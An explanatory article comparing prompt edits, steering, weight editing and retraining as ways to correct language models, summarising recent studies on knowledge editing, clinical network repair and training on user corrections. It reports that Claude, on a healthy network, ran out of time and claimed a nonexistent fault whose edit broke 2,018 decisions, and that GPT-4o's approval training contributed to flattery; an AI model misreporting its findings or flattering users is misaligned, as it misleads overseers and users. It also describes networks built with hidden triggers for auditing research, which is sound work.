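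Overwriting a few neurons can control a language model more firmly than editing its input, but the model might then ignore a correction that a user adds to the prompt. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that keeps Gemma-2-2B's next token the same when the prompt changes. On a sentiment task, fixing an average of 1.5 neurons preserved the output for 92% of the altered prompts. They set each neuron to 6.5 times its highest recorded value, which creates the kind of unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues warn about.

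### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or other input edit | Inputs only | None, unless a program searches for the edit |
| Concept injection | Read and overwrite activations | Tens to hundreds of labelled examples per concept |
| Probe-guided correction | Read and overwrite activations | Labelled examples and a trained probe |
| Concept bottleneck | A form showing the concepts | A model designed and trained for this purpose |
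| Steering | Add to activations | Contrasting texts and a suitable strength |

Changing a model's activations requires access to them, so *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) left out closed models and tested five open ones with up to 9 billion weights. But whoever runs the model can give users a simple way to control the steering. One of the paper's chatbots had a slider that set how strongly steering pushed recommendations towards luxury or low prices. Another had users choose between pairs of answers to find the right strength, and a third estimated it from users' messages.

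Users could still write ordinary requests. When asked for budget camping equipment, a model steered towards luxury suggested affordable items but emphasized comfort. In a study with 14 people, the steered chatbots matched the users' stated preferences better than the one that relied on prompts alone. But everyone used the prompt-only chatbot first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

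## How do input edits compare with weight editing and retraining?

Prompting and steering have to be applied every time the model runs, while weight editing and retraining change the model once and the correction stays. But for any single input, some change to the weights would have exactly the same effect as adding text to the prompt.

### A prompt as a temporary weight change

Suppose an attention layer turns a question into the activations h. When the prompt also contains a correction, the layer's output is h + d instead. The next layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, W. Because $h^T h = |h|^2$, the square of the length of h,

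$W(h+d) = \left(W + \dfrac{(Wd)h^T}{|h|^2}\right)h$

The left side describes the ordinary weights with the correction in the prompt, and the right side describes altered weights without it. The added table has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, h.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that it passes on its input unchanged, and let h = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the correction in the prompt, the layer's result is (1, 1). The formula gives altered weights with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which turn h into (1, 1) as well. But the same altered weights go wrong on other questions, even if the correction shifts their activations by the same d:

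| Activations without the correction | Result with the correction in the prompt | Result with the altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

In a real model, d also varies with the question because attention does, so each question needs its own altered weights. The change is also temporary because the model never computes or stores the altered weights. Deleting the correction from the prompt removes d and leaves W as it was.

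Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Learning without training*. Their proof requires that h is not zero, and it covers any layer that can take in context, such as attention or a recurrent network, followed by a network that starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix. Many weight changes would reproduce the effect of the text, and the rank-one change is the smallest of them. The simple version leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to the next one. A model with skip connections also needs a change to its added constants, and the researchers compare this change to a steering vector. They checked the result on a 10-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to within about a millionth.

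The equation holds for any text, even useless text, and for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that a correction will work. In one special case, with a simplified form of attention and suitably chosen weights, putting examples in the prompt has the same effect as one step of training on them. In an experiment with an ordinary transformer, putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways.

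Dherin and colleagues then tried to turn a prompt into a lasting weight edit. They calculated the exact weight change for each of up to 100 questions and looked for the one fixed change closest to all of them. The more questions they used, the better this "thought patch" reproduced the prompt's effect, including on new questions. The tests used small transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the equation to more positions in the text and more layers, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

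### Repairing a network that ignores an input

For some faults, no honest input edit works. For example, a network might decide whether a request for head-and-neck radiotherapy can go to automated planning or must go to a physicist. One request specifies 66.5 gray (the unit of radiation dose) across the tumour target but limits the mandible, the lower jaw, to 53.1 gray. If too much of the jaw lies inside the target, no plan can meet both goals, and a physicist has to decide. But if every training request with this conflict also broke the rule on the maximum dose, the network could have learned to check only the maximum dose.

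In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) deliberately built networks with this fault and similar ones. The networks with the hidden mandible rule sent every request that broke only that rule to automated planning. If a clerk corrects a mistyped mandible limit on such a request, the decision doesn't change. She could still get the request to a physicist by entering a false maximum dose, but that would be a forcing edit.

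Each network had eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and one output, for a total of 433 parameters. Of the eighteen with a planted fault, twelve had a hidden rule, three had a threshold that was off by 3 gray, and three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of tumour volumes in which they ignored a missing structure. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written protocol and each network's weights, but no data and no way to run code. They asked it to find any fault and return the smallest set of weight changes that would fix it.

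Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, and its edits repaired all 16. The two it missed were among the three triggers. To repair the shifted thresholds, it changed only the constants of one to three hidden units. For most of the hidden rules, it wrote a new check into units that the network hardly used. The researchers compared these edits with fine-tuning on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol, and with a script that added a missing check once someone had specified which rule was broken.

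| Method | Networks repaired | Parameters changed, of 433 | Right decisions made wrong, of about 420,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's weight edits | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53, median 3 | None in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script told the broken rule | 18 of 18 | A few units | None in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the other 6 |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
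| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Fine-tuning repaired more networks, took only 0.6 to 3 seconds per run, and had small side effects with the better schedule. But it changes nearly every number in the network. With the weight edits, a physicist can read the three changed numbers and check what they do, and the rest of the network stays as the hospital approved it.

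The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, because the protocol can label any number of examples for free. Labeling would be far more expensive for a hospital that had to ask doctors for 200,000 labels. The examples also included the kind of request that the network got wrong, so they contained indirect information about the fault.

The main tests missed a problem that made some of the weight edits unsafe. Claude had written weights as large as 20 million into some networks. These edits worked in ordinary arithmetic, but every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that many systems use for speed. In most of these failures, the score became undefined and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

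Editing a network that has no fault can also damage it. Of five healthy networks, Claude cleared only two without being pressed for an answer. On another, it ran out of time and then reported a fault that did not exist, and its two-parameter edit made 2,018 right decisions wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat found that running the networks on test requests detected faults better. This took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks and separated every faulty one from every healthy one. They also expect formal verification, which can prove that a small network follows a rule, to do better than Claude on networks of this size.

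Repairs of the mandible fault also worked on networks with up to 4,801 parameters. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, another language model, GPT-6 Astra, repaired a network that drove a simulated car by changing 6,073 of its 171,664 weights. But when given the weights of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model, GPT-6 Astra could not tell which copy had been trained to agree with its user.

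Editing weights by hand can also break many correct predictions. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), edits to the weights that link concepts to classes in an image classifier corrected 38 predictions and made 17 right ones wrong. Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) limits such damage in ReLU networks by adding a small patch for the region of inputs that activate the same ReLUs as the misclassified input. The patch provably corrects that input and leaves the output unchanged for inputs away from the region. It resembles a hidden rule for a narrow set of cases, so someone still has to check that the new answer is right throughout the region.

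### Why a small weight change can spread

A fact in a language model rarely corresponds to one readable number, but knowledge editing tries to change the fact without retraining the model. ROME, a 2022 method, changes one association by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of a single MLP layer. A prompt reproduces this kind of change for one input. MEMIT extends ROME's approach to many facts. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged, and MEND trains a second network to calculate the change.

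Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why such edits affect unrelated answers. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they vary about 40 million times as much in the strongest direction as in the weakest. The theory measures the effect of an edit in each direction k by

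$R_k = \dfrac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$

Here $c_k$ is how far the edit moves the activations in that direction, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is how much they normally vary there across $n$ samples. If an edit moves the activations by 0.01 in a direction where they normally vary by 10, $R_k$ is 0.001 and the change is negligible. If it also moves them by 0.01 in a direction where they normally vary by 0.001, $R_k$ is 10. That change is ten times the normal variation, so later layers receive activations unlike any they processed in training.

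If every edit pushes in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. In practice, the directions also shift as edits accumulate, which the researchers expect to worsen the distortion.

Ren and colleagues' measurements support the theory only in part. After a single ROME edit, $R_k$ was above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in several layers of the Llama model. But MEMIT and AlphaEdit produced almost the same figures, and with all three methods the model still gave the intended answer to about 80% of the edited questions. A large $R_k$ after one edit therefore doesn't mean that the edit failed, nor does it distinguish good methods from bad ones. Over longer series of edits, a rising $R_k$ accompanied worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but hardly did for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

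### What happens as edits accumulate

A deployed model needs many corrections over time, so the researchers applied edits one after another and tested them all at the end. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the intended answers to the edited questions.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
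| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Testing even a few hundred edits can miss a later failure. MEMIT worked almost as well after 500 edits as after ten, but by 1,000 the model no longer answered any of the questions correctly.

The damage extended to skills unrelated to the edited facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, averaged 53.5% on five mathematics tests before editing. Its average fell to 50.7% after ten ROME edits and to 0% after 100. With AlphaEdit, it still averaged 53.1% after 100 edits, so changing weights does not inevitably cause collapse.

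But AlphaEdit's success depended heavily on the model and settings. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored close to zero after a long series of edits. On Llama-3.1, changing one setting from 1 to 10 raised its score after the full series from 37% to 67%.

Many earlier papers reported almost perfect results for weight editing. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to teacher forcing, a test in which the model receives the correct beginning of the answer while it predicts the rest. They instead had the models write complete answers unaided, as a user would see them. Another language model judged the answers, and people who checked 250 of its verdicts agreed with 96% of them.

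Reasoning models can also undo an edit by rejecting the intended answer as they reason. The tests use many false facts, so that a model can't already have learned the intended answer. One edit was supposed to make the DeepSeek model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?" but then rejected the name and settled on Clovis I. The edit had changed the first word of the answer without changing the other associations the model used while reasoning.

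### Keeping the new fact in the prompt

In-context knowledge editing corrects the same facts through the input. It works much like MemPrompt, but stores new facts instead of users' clarifications. For each question, a program retrieves related facts, filters out those that don't apply and adds the rest to the prompt. Ren and colleagues compared a simple system of this kind, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), with the weight-editing methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the edits in one dataset.

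| Type of question | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question | 2.7 | 69.5 | 84.4 |
| The same question, reworded | 2.4 | 55.5 | 75.6 |
| A question that builds on the new fact | 3.7 | 8.6 | 46.4 |
| An unrelated question | 14.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |

The third row is the closest of these measures to multi-step questions, since it covers questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or follow from the new fact. If an edit changes who runs a company, for example, the model should also name that company when asked which one the new head runs. AlphaEdit taught the model the edited sentence but little of what follows from it. SCR puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can reason from it, but the model still got more than half of these questions wrong.

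The gap was similar for events that involve several facts, such as the founding of a company in a certain city with a certain chief executive. On questions about what followed from such events, Llama-3.1 scored 53.0% with SCR and 14.2% with AlphaEdit.

SCR did less well at leaving other answers alone. In a stricter test, 46% of unrelated answers stayed exactly the same with SCR and 1.3% with AlphaEdit after many edits. A different wording isn't necessarily an error, and SCR did not reduce the score for unrelated questions in the table. But on another dataset, SCR lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score for unrelated questions from 29.7% to 11.6%. Irrelevant retrieved facts can distort an answer, much as irrelevant memories do in a personal assistant.

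GRACE, which also keeps corrections in an external memory, left every unrelated answer unchanged. But the Llama-3.1 model edited with GRACE gave the intended answer to reworded versions of the edited questions only 2.7% of the time. GRACE doesn't disturb unrelated answers because its corrections hardly apply beyond the original wording.

For a single correction, weight editing can be the better choice. On Qwen3-14B, a larger model, ROME produced the intended answer in 68.5% of cases after one edit, compared with 49.3% for SCR. After the full series of edits, ROME fell to 0.1% and SCR rose to 85.4%. It is unclear why a fuller store would help so much, so the 49.3% may understate what SCR can do. Ren and colleagues also found that weight-editing methods improved when combined with SCR's retrieval, so an operator with access to the weights can use both.

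### Newer methods for weight editing

Several papers from 2026 address how to keep weight edits working when a model is edited many times. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) explains that protecting everything the model has learned makes each new edit add to the conditions the next must meet, while relaxing those conditions can let new edits overwrite old ones and weaken general skills. The paper's method, RLSEdit, is designed to find a compromise that it can update after each edit.

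*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests repeated edits to facts about the same subject. After 40 edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its method, RoSE, had an overall instruction-following score of 64.9%, ahead of AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it led up to 20 edits with a score of 67.3%, but dropped to 59.2% after 40. The paper concludes that RoSE suits short and medium series of edits and would need an extension for longer ones.

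*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the strongest claim. According to the paper, its method, GLIME, significantly improves how well edited facts carry over to other questions, even after 5,000 edits, and limits the damage to the rest of the model. GLIME repeats earlier edits during later ones and restricts the directions the weights can move in. It also trains the model to prefer good complete answers, which reduces the risk of it learning only one sentence. These claims still need an independent test like the one Ren and colleagues ran, because older methods also looked better in their developers' own evaluations.

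The boundary between input edits and weight editing is becoming less clear. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) addresses the same problems, forgetting and collapse, but its method, LightEdit, retrieves the facts needed to answer a question and requires little training. LightEdit is therefore closer to an input edit with a trained selector than to ROME.

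### Editing time and answering time

The two approaches also take time at different stages. Storing a sentence takes almost no time, but SCR then has to search the store for each question, and the model has to process a longer prompt. A weight edit takes longer to make, but the model then answers as fast as before. Ren and colleagues found no method that was among the best for both editing speed and answering speed. In general, the closer a method was to changing weights rather than storing plain text, the longer each edit took.

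A weight edit takes time once, while retrieval delays every answer that uses it, so which takes less time overall depends on the number of questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an edit takes 20 seconds and retrieval adds 0.1 seconds to each answer. The edit saves time overall after 200 questions. If the program searches the store for every question, all questions count toward the 200, not only those about the edited fact. The calculation leaves out the time someone needs to test the edited model for side effects, which is likely to be far longer than 20 seconds.

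### Training on users' corrections

People who use an AI agent often have to make the same correction repeatedly. Retraining can end this if the model learns the general pattern behind the corrections. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested this on agents that asked unnecessary questions. For example, a user asks an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though there is only one. Four of the five models asked a question in more than 80% of such clear cases.

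In each test, the agent received a one-line task and a list of three items. It could act on an item or ask one question. Every clear task had an ambiguous version with the same wording but a different list, where the agent should ask a question. A rule-based program acted as the supervisor and corrected the agent whenever it asked an unnecessary question. Two human annotators largely agreed with the program's judgments.

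The obvious input edit, an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, increased the number of corrections Qwen2.5-3B needed per 200 tasks in all three runs, from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. Steering that acted only when the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question reduced the number to between 0 and 9.

The researchers then trained the models on the corrections using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The training data also included tasks that each model had handled well, with its own replies, to preserve its good behaviour. One version applied the training to all layers, and the other applied it only to the layers where an activation intervention had changed the decision.

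To pass, a trained model had to reduce the corrections it needed on new tasks by at least half. The supervisor's burden, scored as one point for each task watched and two for each correction, also had to fall by at least half. The number of justified questions could drop by no more than 10 out of about 100, and the score on a test of general abilities could drop by no more than 5 points.

| Model | Training on all layers | Training on selected layers |
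|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Failed all 3 runs: too few justified questions | Passed all 3 runs |
| gemma-2-2b | Passed its only run | Failed its only run: never asked again |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed all 3 runs | Failed all 3 runs: too few justified questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 2 of 3 runs | Failed all 3 runs: justified questions fell by 51 to 92 |
| Phi-4 | Passed all 3 runs | Passed 1 of 3 runs |

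Ordinary training on all layers was thus the safer choice for most models, passing 9 of 10 runs outside Qwen. When it failed, the number of corrections still fell, so that number alone would not have revealed the damage. On Qwen, the supervisor's burden fell by 78% to 86%, but the model also stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 questions it should have asked.

The gemma model had an extreme form of the same problem. After training on selected layers, it acted on all 100 clear requests and all 100 ambiguous ones. It had learned "never ask" instead of "ask only when the request is unclear". When the researchers let training change more layers, gemma learned this crude rule first, and learned the correct one only once about 69% of its layers could change. The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict which version would work on a given model, but both prediction rules they wrote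 down beforehand failed on new models.

In the same project, an input edit completely fixed one fault. In 45% to 67% of tasks, agents based on three different models asked a justified question, received the answer and asked again. The software that ran the agents had left their earlier question out of the prompt. When the researchers added it, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they checked. Training would have changed the weights to fix a problem caused by a missing line of text. The training on all layers then brought the fault back in Qwen, which asked again in 9 to 15 of 100 tasks even though its earlier question was now in the prompt.

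These results come from a very small setting. Only 5 of 13 candidate model families were suitable, because the others always asked, never asked or couldn't follow the reply format. The corrections were also consistent and correct, whereas real users contradict each other and make mistakes. Feedback from real users can also train a model to behave badly, as when OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on users' approval contributed to flattery.

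### The three remedies side by side

The table compares the remedies on the six tests of a correction. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they show typical strengths and weaknesses but not an exact ranking.

| Test | Input edit | Weight editing | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this case fixed? | 84% of edited facts with SCR; no honest edit works if the network ignores the field | 83% of facts after one AlphaEdit edit; 16 of 18 small clinical networks | All 18 small clinical networks |
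| Does the fix generalise? | 76% of reworded questions and 46% of questions that build on the fact | 56% and 9% with AlphaEdit after many edits | Supervisor's burden on new tasks fell by 78% to 86% on Qwen with training on all layers |
| Is it local? | 46% of unrelated answers stayed exactly the same with SCR | 1.3% stayed the same with AlphaEdit after many edits; 14 of 16 clinical repairs broke no tested decision | Median of 3 or 32 clinical decisions broken; Qwen asked too few justified questions |
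| Does it last? | Only while the text is in the prompt; stored notes can go out of date | Until the weights change again; MEMIT's edits failed between 500 and 1,000 edits | Until the provider replaces the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o |
| What does it cost? | Almost nothing to store, but retrieval slows down every answer | More time per edit, no delay afterwards, and tests for side effects | Labelled examples, 200,000 in the clinical test, and a check of the whole model |
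| Who can apply it? | Users and operators | Developers, or anyone who runs a model with published weights | Developers, and sometimes operators through fine-tuning |
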